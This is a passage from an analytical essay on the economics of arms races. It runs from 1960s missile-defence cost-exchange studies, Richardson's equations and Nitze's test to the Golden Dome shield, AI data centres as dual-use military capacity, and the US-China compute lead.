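| 70% | $260 million | 10.4 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 80% | $500 million | 20 | – | – |

The cost of offsetting one more missile is the damage it does divided by the damage that one more dollar prevents. This cost rose with protection, because the extra missile did more damage and the extra dollar prevented less. With no missile defence, the first 210 Soviet missiles would destroy about 46% of American industry, or 0.22 percentage points each, and the next 190 would destroy another 13%, or 0.07 points each. A poorly protected country would already have lost its biggest cities, so another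 missile would do little further damage and be cheap to offset, whereas a well-protected country would still have those cities to lose. Against 400 missiles, the first defences cost about $1.2 billion for each percentage point of industry saved. The last ones cost $1.8 billion, because they covered less valuable places and each defended area needed a $400 million radar installation.

Stopping a Soviet missile aimed at a defended city could cost more than twice as much as the missile, even though a single interceptor cost $1.25 million, a twentieth of the missile's price. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), the fuller version that followed in September, assumed that the missile carried five warheads and 22 decoys that the radars could not tell apart. Shooting down all 27 objects at $2 million each would cost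 $54 million, while the missile cost about $22 million by the study's formula.

Attacking silos improved the ratios in the January table because one American missile could threaten three Soviet ones at the same site. The Soviet Union could remove most of that advantage by spreading its missiles out, which raised the ratio from 0.9 to 3 at 70% survival. Attacking silos also works only if the missiles are still in them, so it helps most when the United States strikes first.

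The September study was more optimistic than its later reputation suggests. It estimated that the United States would have to spend between 0.75 and 1.5 times as much as the Soviet Union in total for 70% of its population to survive, and between 1.2 and 2.2 times as much for 85%. It concluded that the United States could limit damage significantly "within reasonable costs". Kent later wrote that the published ratios were too low because they used the official exchange rate for the rouble, and that McNamara saw corrected ratios of about 2 to 1 for 70% survival and probably 6 to 1 for 90%. That explanation is puzzling, because the September study says it priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them. But for some steps in its table, the ratio of added American to added Soviet spending is as bad as Kent's corrected figure for 70%. If the Soviet Union raised its spending on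 land-based missiles from $24 billion to $30 billion and bought nothing else, the United States would have to spend another $13.8 billion to keep 70% of Americans alive, or $2.30 for each added Soviet dollar.

### McNamara's case against Nike-X

By Kent's account, McNamara said that this was a race the United States probably wouldn't win and should avoid. He also said critics would point out that 70% survival still meant some 60 million dead. He suggested instead negotiating a treaty to restrict nationwide defences, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1972.

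In November 1965 he rejected the Army's proposal to fully deploy Nike-X, a system of radars and interceptors around cities that would have cost $15.7 billion to build and $861 million a year to run. His draft memorandum to President Johnson, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), estimates American deaths in 1975 with and without a Soviet response. The costs below cover ten years and include the forces needed for assured destruction.

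| American programme | Soviet force | Cost | Deaths if the Soviet Union strikes first | Deaths if the United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing civil defence | As expected | $18.2 billion | 130–135 million | 95–105 million |
| Full fallout shelters | As expected | $20.4 billion | 110–115 million | 80–85 million |
| Nike-X at 47 cities and other measures | As expected | $52.5 billion | 50–80 million | 20–30 million |
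| Nike-X at 47 cities and other measures | Enlarged in response | $60.8 billion | 75–100 million | 25–40 million |

Without a Soviet response, the full programme would save between 50 and 85 million lives in a Soviet first strike. The response would reduce that by 20 to 25 million and add $8.3 billion to American costs, mainly because the United States would need more weapons to get past new Soviet defences. The programme would still save at least 30 million lives, so the table alone doesn't justify rejecting it. McNamara's case also depended on his argument that even larger Soviet responses were possible, and that each would cost the Soviet Union substantially less than it would cost the United States to counter. The Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office found, according to the Office of the Historian, that deaths would be very high whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or about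 52.

The last column points to provocation as well, because city defences work best against an enemy that has already been hit.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, had devised a model of such a race in the 1930s. If x and y are the arms of two states, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two states add arms. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the burden of each state's own arms limits its buildup. The constants g and h represent grievances or ambitions that would lead each state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Negative values of g and h represent goodwill.

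The first state stops adding arms when ky − ax + g = 0, which gives x = (k/a)y + g/a. Each extra unit of y therefore raises the level at which the first state is content by k/a. Similarly, each extra unit of x raises the second state's level by l/b. If the first state adds one unit, its rival eventually adds l/b, and the first state responds to that with kl/ab. The race dies down if this last number is less than one, so the condition for stability is

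ab > kl

The full equations give the same condition. Disturbances grow or fade at rates λ that satisfy λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0, and both rates are negative only when ab exceeds kl. The two states then settle at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

The race is stable if, for example, a and b are 0.4, k and l are 0.2, and g and h are 10. Each state then responds to an extra unit of its rival's arms with half a unit, so if one state adds a unit, its rival adds half a unit, and the first state responds with another quarter. Both settle at 50 units. If both start at 100, the burden of arms outweighs fear, and each begins by cutting 10 units a year.

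If k and l rise to 0.5, the race is unstable because kl (0.25) exceeds ab (0.16). Two states that start at 50 units each at first add 15 a year each. They reach about 308 each after ten years and 1,008 after twenty. An unstable race can also lead to disarmament. If g and h are −10 instead of 10, two states that start at 110 arm without limit, while two that start at 90 disarm completely.

The cost-exchange ratio fits into this model. Suppose a defender insists on cancelling every new dollar of offence and has to spend $2 to do it, so k/a is 2. The attacker insists on restoring its threat and needs only 50 cents for each new dollar of defence, so l/b is 0.5. The product is exactly one, and no pair of budgets satisfies both sides, because the defender wants its cities safe and the attacker wants them exposed. The race continues until one side settles for less, and the defender spends twice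 as much as the attacker in each round. The ratio therefore helps to predict which side will give up first, but not whether either will.

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. McNamara's treaty proposal was an attempt to stop and think, which in the model means lowering k and l by agreement.

### Nitze's test

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, set two conditions for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against large nuclear attacks. Its defences had to be survivable, because a rival that could easily destroy them would have a reason to do so at the start of a war. They also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning adding defence had to cost less than adding enough offence to overcome it.

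The second condition is a marginal-return rule because it compares the next dollar on each side and ignores past spending. In Kent's January study, with three Soviet missiles at each site and 70% of American industry surviving, the United States would have spent 3.3 times as much as the Soviet Union in total, mostly to counter submarines and hidden missiles that American missiles couldn't hit. After that, each further Soviet dollar would have cost only 90 cents to offset, so Nitze's rule would have allowed the next purchase even though a planner looking at the totals would have stopped.

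The rule also accounts for the rival's response, dy/dx, without forecasting it. If extra offence costs more than the defence it cancels, the rival has little financial reason to build it, and the state probably keeps the full direct benefit of its investment. If the extra offence costs less, the state should expect to lose that benefit. The rule doesn't measure how large the benefit is, so a defence can pass and still be a poor use of money.

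### Golden Dome

The United States is again planning a national missile shield. President Trump ordered the programme, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025 and put its cost at $175 billion. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that the Pentagon's estimate is now $185 billion, with completion expected by 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses costs for Congress, published its estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years in May 2026. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that senators were still questioning the programme's cost and effectiveness that October.

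About 60% of the CBO's total is for interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles during the three to five minutes their rockets burn. A hit that early destroys all the warheads and decoys on board. But the satellites have to fly low to be close enough, and at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports the CBO's estimate that engaging ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites, at about $720 billion over 20 years. Each satellite costs $22 million and lasts five years, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year.

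That comes to 780 satellites and $72 billion for each missile. Most of the money goes on building and replacing satellites, so the cost should rise roughly in proportion to the number of missiles launched together, and $72 billion is a fair guess at the cost of offsetting an eleventh missile. Even if Russia or China paid as much as $1 billion for another missile and its silo, the cost-exchange ratio would be about 72 to 1. The price of a satellite would have to fall to about $300,000 to bring the ratio down to 1 to 1. The ratio would be better for the defender if a rival launched its missiles over several hours, because fresh satellites would have time to arrive, but the rival has no reason to do that.

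Kent's team had run into the same problem. In its September 1964 study, the team considered BAMBI, a scheme that needed 270 satellites in orbit to keep ten over the Soviet launch sites. It left BAMBI out of the final mix partly because the costs and reliability were so uncertain. The team also noted that a few large missiles would need only a few gaps in the coverage to get through. This bears on Nitze's first condition too, because a rival that could destroy satellites as they passed overhead could make its own gap.

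General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, replied that the CBO "is not estimating what I'm building", as the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* (2026) reports. He may well be right. At the CBO's prices, the Pentagon's $185 billion would buy only enough satellites to defend against two or three missiles, so the Pentagon must be planning a much smaller space layer, expecting much cheaper satellites, or paying for part of the system from other budgets. Guetlein also told Congress that the space interceptors won't go into production if they aren't affordable at scale. That is a sensible budget rule, but it is a weaker test than Nitze's, because a defence that the United States can easily afford still fails if Russia can cancel it for less.

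On the published figures, the space layer fails Nitze's test against Russia and China by a wide margin. The ground-based layers might do better, but the CBO found that even the complete $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large attack by either country.

### Whether the rivals were really racing

Nitze's test matters most if rivals respond. Albert Wohlstetter spent much of the 1970s attacking the belief that they do so automatically. According to Zarate and Sokolski's collection, the historian Michael Howard judged that Wohlstetter had demolished the idea that Soviet weapons policy was simply a reaction to the American threat. Wohlstetter's best evidence was that American strategic spending fell after the mid-1950s while Soviet missile forces grew enormously. In Richardson's model, American spending should have risen as those forces grew.

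McNamara's own forecasts support Wohlstetter. In the November 1965 memorandum, he forecast between 500 and 800 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the Soviet Union had about 1,300. As an example of a large Soviet response to Nike-X, he assumed 1,550 by 1975. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 by then, although the United States had never built defences around its cities. If the Soviet Union would have built those missiles anyway, McNamara overestimated how much of the build-up he could prevent by not deploying Nike-X, and the system would have been worth more than he thought. The Soviet Union may instead have been responding, several years late, to the American missile lead of the early 1960s, in which case part of the arms-race thesis would still hold. Either way, a model in which each side promptly matches the other is wrong for this period.

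Missile defence did produce reactions, some of which never appeared in a budget. In the 1960s American intelligence suspected that about 40 sites around Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, held anti-missile interceptors, and war planners assigned 200 warheads to destroy them. Kent checked the arithmetic, assuming 15 interceptors per site, each with an 80% chance of stopping a warhead. Of 1,000 American warheads, 520 would get through if all were fired straight at their targets, and about 695 would if 160 to 200 were first used on the sites. The sites turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. Wohlstetter's spending totals would miss this response because it only changed where existing weapons were aimed.

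### Defence against small arsenals

An unfavourable cost-exchange ratio matters less when the rival has little money. If a small state can spend only another $2 billion on missiles, then at a ratio of 5 to 1 the defender would have to spend at most another $10 billion, which a rich country might gladly pay to save a city. McNamara accepted this argument. The memorandum that rejected the full Nike-X system kept open the option of a light defence against China. This would cost $5 billion to $8 billion and, by the memorandum's estimate, have a fairly high chance of preventing any substantial damage.

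How well a missile defence works depends heavily on the size of the attack. In 1991 Kent considered a defence of 200 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success. It would stop 140 of 1,000 warheads and let 860 through. If only 50 warheads were fired, the same defence could aim four interceptors at each, and on average fewer than one warhead would get through, assuming that misses were independent and there were no decoys. Such a defence could protect a country from a small nuclear power while barely weakening a large one's ability to retaliate, so the large power would have little reason to respond.

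The strongest case for part of Golden Dome is defence against a regional adversary such as North Korea. The CBO thought the system could fully engage an attack by such an adversary, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US budget watchdog estimates Golden Dome will cost $1.2 trillion*. The United States already has 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, enough for 11 warheads at four shots each, and adding more could be worthwhile. The case for the space layer is much weaker. By building ten more missiles that it could launch together, North Korea could force the United States to spend another $720 billion at the CBO's prices.

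Even a leaky defence can complicate a larger attack. In Kent's September study, a Soviet missile aimed at a defended city carried five 200-kiloton warheads and decoys instead of one ten-megaton warhead. That change cut the area the missile could flatten by nearly two-thirds, before the defence had intercepted anything. Poor planning by the attacker would help the defence even more. The January study found that $15.1 billion of protection, mostly missile defence, would save about 7% of American industry from a well-planned attack of moderate size, but up to 35% if the Soviet Union insisted on hitting the most valuable cities first.

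An attacker can respond to uncertainty, however, by buying extra weapons. Kent himself advised war planners to prepare for the worst case, and at Tallinn this meant 200 warheads for a defence that did not exist. Russia and China have already warned in a joint statement that Golden Dome could set off an arms race, as Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026) notes. The Pentagon has published little about the design, so Russian and Chinese planners have to guess how large it will be, and cautious ones will build against the CBO's version even if Guetlein builds something smaller.

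## AI data centres: dual-use capability that is not stockpiled

Governments paid for warheads and interceptors, but companies have paid for most of the AI data centres built since 2024 and expect to earn the money back from customers. The specialised chips in these data centres can also do military work, so a country's military potential can grow very quickly without its government deciding that it needs more.

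### The build-out since 2024

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

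The capacity to run agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Agents keep a long record of their work in memory, so this capacity depends on the chips' memory and the connections between chips as well as on their speed at arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives one Nvidia GB300 chip as equal to eight older H200s on this measure of capacity. When Epoch checked the measure against a real model, the GB300 handled only about half the work predicted. Epoch expects growth to slow, because the next Nvidia chip should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

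The largest AI data centre by power is the one Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee second at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, third at 824. About a fifth of Epoch's power estimates are probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order could be different.

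The largest data centres are growing about as fast as chip sales, or faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It also reports that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per megawatt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured a slower doubling time of nine months for earlier systems, whose hardware costs nearly doubled every year.

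Five American companies bear most of the cost. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that if these trends continued, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

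The military is a small customer by comparison. The security writer Jackie Singh (2026) reports in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth at most $200 million in July 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of another. The Pentagon agreement averages at most $100 million a year, which would cover less than three days of that rent.

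### A lead that fades

AI chips become outdated quickly, unlike warheads, which keep for years. When sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the past two years make up about 84% of all the computing power ever sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that recent shipments would make up most of the total even if chips lasted for ever. In practice they last several years, though analysts disagree about how many. Many owners will replace working chips because newer ones are so much better. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, at 5.5 times the price.

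Suppose a leader has nine times its rival's computing power, roughly the American lead over China on some estimates. The leader replaces chips as they wear out but adds no capacity, while the rival's capacity doubles every nine months. The rival catches up after log₂ 9, or about 3.2, doublings, a little over 28 months. The last column uses the ratio form of the contest success function, x / (x + y).

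| Months | Leader's capacity | Rival's capacity | Ratio | Leader's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 900 | 200 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 18 | 900 | 400 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 27 | 900 | 800 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| 36 | 900 | 1,600 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

By contrast, if 400 warheads were enough to deter the rival at the start, they would still be enough after 36 months, even if the rival's arsenal had also grown 16-fold, as long as the 400 could still survive an attack and get through the rival's defences.

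The 28-month estimate depends on the growth rates. If the leader also stopped replacing old chips and lost a fifth of its capacity each year, its lead would be gone in about 23 months. A rival whose capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold a year would need only about 17 months to catch up. But the nine-month doubling describes worldwide sales, most of them to American companies, and a rival that can't buy the best chips may well grow more slowly. If its capacity doubled only every 18 months, it would take 57 months to catch up with a leader that stood still.

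A state can also lose its lead in compute without losing security, because some military tasks have a fixed size. If an agency has enough chips to examine every satellite image it receives each day, a rival's new data centres don't make that capacity inadequate. For such tasks, a state can have enough compute, just as it can have enough warheads. In contests such as attack and defence in cyberspace, capacity matters relative to the other side's. A planner deciding how much compute is enough has to separate these two kinds of demand, because only the second requires a state to keep pace with its rival.

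An old chip may gain commercial value even as its share of the world's capacity shrinks. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Epoch AI found that chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which supports his claim. Better models may be part of the reason, since they let the same chip do more valuable work. The H100 is still as fast as it was when new, but a military rival may now have many more chips.

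AI models also become outdated. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares generations of AI models with generations of combat aircraft, where a small modern fleet can beat a larger old one. It proposes measuring a country's AI power by its total computing power and the number of leading models it has in the latest generation, in the last three generations and across all generations. The aircraft comparison is useful but makes AI look harder to renew than it is. An air force has to buy new aircraft to move to the next generation, whereas a data centre can often run a new model on the chips it already has.

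Clancy and Naugle also point out that data centres are physical targets, citing Iranian drone attacks on them. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city cannot be hidden the way warheads are hidden in submarines. A country's lead in computing power may therefore be smaller a month into a war than it was in peacetime.

### Moving capacity between civilian and military work

A contract to rent Colossus 1 transferred computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s from one company to another. In an emergency, a government could in principle obtain computing power in a similar way, by outbidding other customers or ordering companies to give it priority. Secret work needs secure buildings, separate networks and cleared staff, so preparing a data centre for it would take longer than signing a contract, but much less time than building a new data centre.

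The US military already uses commercial models. Anthropic's model ran on classified networks through Palantir's software, under terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop these limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the company be labelled a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Even so, the Washington Post reported that the military was using the model to propose targets in the American campaign against Iran. According to Singh's account of that report, commanders depended on the model so heavily that the administration was prepared to force Anthropic to keep providing access until a replacement was available.

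This episode complicates the idea that the state can simply call on civilian capacity as a reserve. The Pentagon was renting this capability from a company that could object to how it was used, whereas it owns its missiles. The episode also suggests that a government that wants the capability badly enough may proceed despite an objection, so a foreign planner would be unwise to rely on a company's terms of use as a limit.

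### Cyber tools that perish

Tools for breaking into computers are perishable in a different way. Many depend on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and they stop working once somebody finds and fixes it. *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), by Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev, models the choice between using such a tool now and keeping it for later. It gives each tool two properties. Persistence, P, is the chance that an unused tool will still work in the next period. Stealth, written Q here, is the chance that a tool will still work after being used.

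Let s be what the attacker would gain by using the tool today and V the value of having a working tool. Leaving aside any discount on future gains, using the tool yields s + QV and waiting yields PV, so the attacker should use it when

s ≥ (P − Q) · V

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each month, from 1 (quiet) to 6 (crisis). The table shows the best policy for three tools.

| Tool | Persistence | Stealth | Use it when the stakes are | Value of holding it |
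|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting, but exposed by use | 0.9 | 0 | 5 or 6 | 4.6 |
| Perishable and exposed by use | 0.5 | 0 | 2 or more | 3.6 |
| Lasting and stealthy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 or more | 18.2 |

Waiting for a crisis makes more sense when a capability has high persistence and low stealth. Axelrod and Iliev applied this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its persistence was low because it relied on several unknown flaws, any of which somebody might have fixed at any time, and its stealth was high because it was built to stay hidden. Both favoured using it as soon as it was ready.

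The rule also has different implications for warheads and chips. An unused warhead lasts for years, so P is close to 1, and a used one is gone, so Q is zero. Its owner should therefore wait for the highest possible stakes. Running a chip barely shortens its life, so P and Q are almost equal and the right-hand side of the rule is close to zero. The chip's owner should run it all the time on whatever work is available, which in peacetime is mostly commercial.

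Cyber tools stop working as the flaws they exploit are fixed, so an agency must keep finding new ones to maintain its stockpile. If it wants 100 working tools and half stop working each year, it must find 50 new ones a year, even if it never uses any. If a tenth stop working, it needs only ten. A rival that fixes flaws faster therefore makes the stockpile more expensive to maintain without attacking anything.

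### When customers cover the cost

Economists describe spending on arms as a choice between guns and butter. In Robert Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993), two states repeatedly divide their income between consumption and military forces, and each decides whether to attack. Arms have no value in themselves, so each state wants only enough to deter or defeat the other. In the net-return formula, a state stops adding arms when the marginal security return has fallen to c, the value of what it gives up.

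A data centre can earn more than it costs, in which case its owner gives up nothing by building it. Suppose a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $12 billion a year, within the range of $10 billion to $13 billion that Patel's interviewer quoted for renting one. The first gigawatt adds security worth $24 billion a year to the country, and each later one adds $3 billion less, until the ninth adds none. Customers would pay $19.5 billion a year for the first gigawatt and $0.5 billion less for each one after it. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

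| Gigawatt | Security return | Revenue | Cost | Net gain to a government buying only security | Net gain to a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 19.5 | 12 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 5th | 12 | 17.5 | 12 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 9th | 0 | 15.5 | 12 | −12 | 3.5 |
| 12th | 0 | 14 | 12 | −12 | 2 |
| 16th | 0 | 12 | 12 | −12 | 0 |

A government that earned nothing from the capacity would stop at five gigawatts. Companies build 16 gigawatts, and the last seven add nothing to the country's security. Customers value the extra capacity at more than it costs, so it isn't wasted. But we can't infer from the size of the build-out that it is making the country safer.

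Suppose that each gigawatt after the ninth alarms a rival enough to reduce the country's security by an amount worth $2 billion a year. The country as a whole should stop at the 12th, where revenue of $14 billion just covers the cost and the harm. The companies don't bear the harm, so they still build 16. A government could correct this by charging them $2 billion a year for each gigawatt beyond the ninth. To limit a nuclear arsenal, a government only had to stop buying weapons, but to limit data centre capacity it has to restrain companies that want to build more.

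Commercial demand makes a large reserve cheap to build, but it also makes diverting that capacity to the military expensive in peacetime. With 16 gigawatts running, an agency that takes over one gigawatt has to pay at least the $12 billion that customers would have paid for it.

It isn't yet clear that customers will cover the whole cost. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and all five of the big builders are profitable. But companies pay for a data centre upfront and deduct its cost from their profits over several years, so a mistake would be slow to show up in profits. The Next Web reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues note in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the railway, electrification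 and dot-com booms all ended in downturns after companies overspent.

A crash would return the decision to governments. In the example, the country would at first have far more computing power than it needed, with 11 gigawatts beyond what its treasury would choose to pay for. That surplus would shrink in relative terms as the chips aged and other countries bought newer ones. Within a few years, the government might have to decide for the first time how much computing power to buy for security alone.

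### What an arms-control agreement would count

New START limited deployed warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. These have little civilian use, so inspectors didn't have to work out what they were for. An agreement on AI could count chips, models or military uses, but all of these are poor units to count compared with warheads.

Chips are easier to count than AI models or military uses. Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits and other public evidence to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, and a government could presumably do better. But most chips have no connection with weapons or even with the most advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers of frontier models used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Meta uses much of its capacity to select advertisements and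 posts for its users. Models are closer to what worries governments, but they are files that somebody can copy in secret. Military uses are closest of all, but from outside a data centre they look the same as any other use.

States have faced this problem before with merchant ships, which a navy could arm in wartime. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left merchant fleets unlimited but banned peacetime preparations for arming them, except for strengthening decks to carry guns of up to six inches. The rule was workable because a gun mounting was visible and served no commercial purpose. A data centre, by contrast, may need little more than a secure network and security-cleared staff to take on military work, and a bank or hospital might have legitimate reasons to want both.

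Negotiators would therefore have to assess latent capability, meaning what a country could turn to military use within a given time. Suppose a country has computing power equal to 10 million H100s and its armed forces use 1% of it. If it could transfer another 20% within three months, its latent capability is 21 times what its armed forces use now. A rival would badly underestimate this if it counted only present military use, and would overestimate it nearly fivefold if it counted every chip. Cautious planners lean towards the higher figure, as the Americans did over the Tallinn sites, so ordinary commercial growth can look like a military build-up.

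Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Dual use alone doesn't prevent an agreement. But when the uses are hard to distinguish, catching cheating requires intrusive inspections, and these expose many unrelated secrets if the technology is widely integrated. Agreements are least likely when both conditions hold, because any inspection good enough to catch violations reveals more than states can accept.

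AI data centres seem to meet both conditions. To confirm that a site was doing no military work, an inspector might have to examine what its customers were running, including banks' records, companies' designs and the weights of models that cost billions of dollars to develop, all of which a rival government would want.

The argument has a gap, however, because an agreement needn't distinguish between uses. It could limit the total number of chips, the size of the largest site or, as some proposals of 2026 would, how capable models may become. Inspectors would then have no reason to look at customers' work, though confirming a limit on capability raises other problems. Such limits would also restrict valuable civilian work. In the example above, a cap at nine gigawatts would not reduce security, but it would deprive customers of seven gigawatts that are worth more to them than they cost,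 a kind of loss that nuclear negotiators never had to weigh.

### Whether this is an arms race

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on military technology, rejected the term "arms race" for AI competition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). An arms race is usually defined as a military rivalry that drives spending up unusually fast. Scharre pointed out that armed forces were spending only a small part of their budgets on AI, which is a general-purpose technology more like electricity than a weapon. He still thought the rivalry was dangerous, because each side might cut testing short for fear that the other would field a system first.

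Spending has since grown unusually fast by any standard, so Scharre's case now depends on what is driving the growth. Most of the money comes from companies competing for customers. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX have each held the record for the largest site at some point since September 2024, and they compete for it mainly with one another.

In Richardson's equations, commercial demand belongs in the constant g, which represents a country's drive to build regardless of what its rival does, and fear of the rival belongs in k. In the earlier example of a stable race, k was 0.2 and two identical countries each settled at 50 units. An agreement that removed all fear would halve that to 25. If k were only 0.05, each would settle at about 29, and removing all fear would lower that by an eighth. Nobody has measured k for AI data centres, but if it is small, reassurance between governments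 would do little to slow construction.

Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) add in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. They argue that a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering or crippling its rival, and that a leader's discoveries help its pursuers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it worked. The release alone showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its model's answers and train their own models on them.

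Copying raises dy/dx at little expense to the rival. It weakens the case for training a better model more than the case for owning more chips, because a country that has copied a model still needs chips to run it. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads based on industrial capacity can last for decades, as they have in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines.

The best argument against them is that AI may soon improve itself, so that even a temporary lead would grow. They reply that this would require accelerating returns, while technologies usually show diminishing returns, and that electricity and factories would become the limit. That was reasonable in May 2026, but AI has since taken on more of the research. In October, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. More use doesn't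 prove faster progress, and it may be far from enough to make a lead permanent. But if a 28-month lead let a country's AI research pull further ahead, that lead would be worth much more than the ratio form implies.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Hegseth signed in January 2026, refers to an "AI arms race" and tells the armed forces to become "AI-first". Under the heading "Speed Wins", it says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't do what their users intend. It creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law, and it orders officials to include permission for "any lawful use" in contracts for AI services.

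Singh quotes the strategy's requirement that military systems be designed so that components can be replaced as quickly as commercial ones. This makes sense whether or not there is a race, because if models become outdated within months, an army that needs years to replace one will always be using an old one. The claim about risk, however, depends on how much a few months' delay would reduce security and how much an unreliable system would. Those amounts surely differ between a program that summarises reports and one that proposes targets, so a single rule for both can't be right.

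"Arms race" therefore describes the Pentagon's policy on adopting AI fairly well and the construction of data centres poorly. The term could come to fit both. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can produce one, since each government treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Officials in Beijing can read the Pentagon's strategy and see the data centres in satellite images, and they have little reason to assume that the buildings are only for business.

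## The American compute lead over China

American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and many American officials regard the country's AI lead over China as vital to its security. Extra compute could add to that security directly, by running more copies of existing models. It could also speed up research and so extend the frontier lead, the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's. For research, the marginal security return is a product of three terms:

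dS/dC = dS/dL · dL/dv · dv/dC

Here C is compute, v is research speed and L is the frontier lead. The terms on the right are the security gained per month of lead, the lead gained per unit of speed, and the speed gained per unit of compute. If any of them is close to zero, extra compute for research adds almost nothing to security.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the compute ratio vary mostly because they compare different things. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, uses one ratio for the two countries and another for individual AI labs. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites a forecast. Just Security reports national shares of compute from the Federal Reserve, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American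 think tank.

| Ratio | What it compares | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart | Parrack |
| 5.3 to 1 | Shares of the world's high-end AI compute (74% and 14%) | Just Security |
| 9 to 1 | The two countries' AI compute | Parrack |
| 11 to 1 | Future access to compute if the United States tightens its export controls | Anthropic |
| 16 to 1 | The top labs in each country, counting compute that Chinese labs rent abroad | ChinaTalk |

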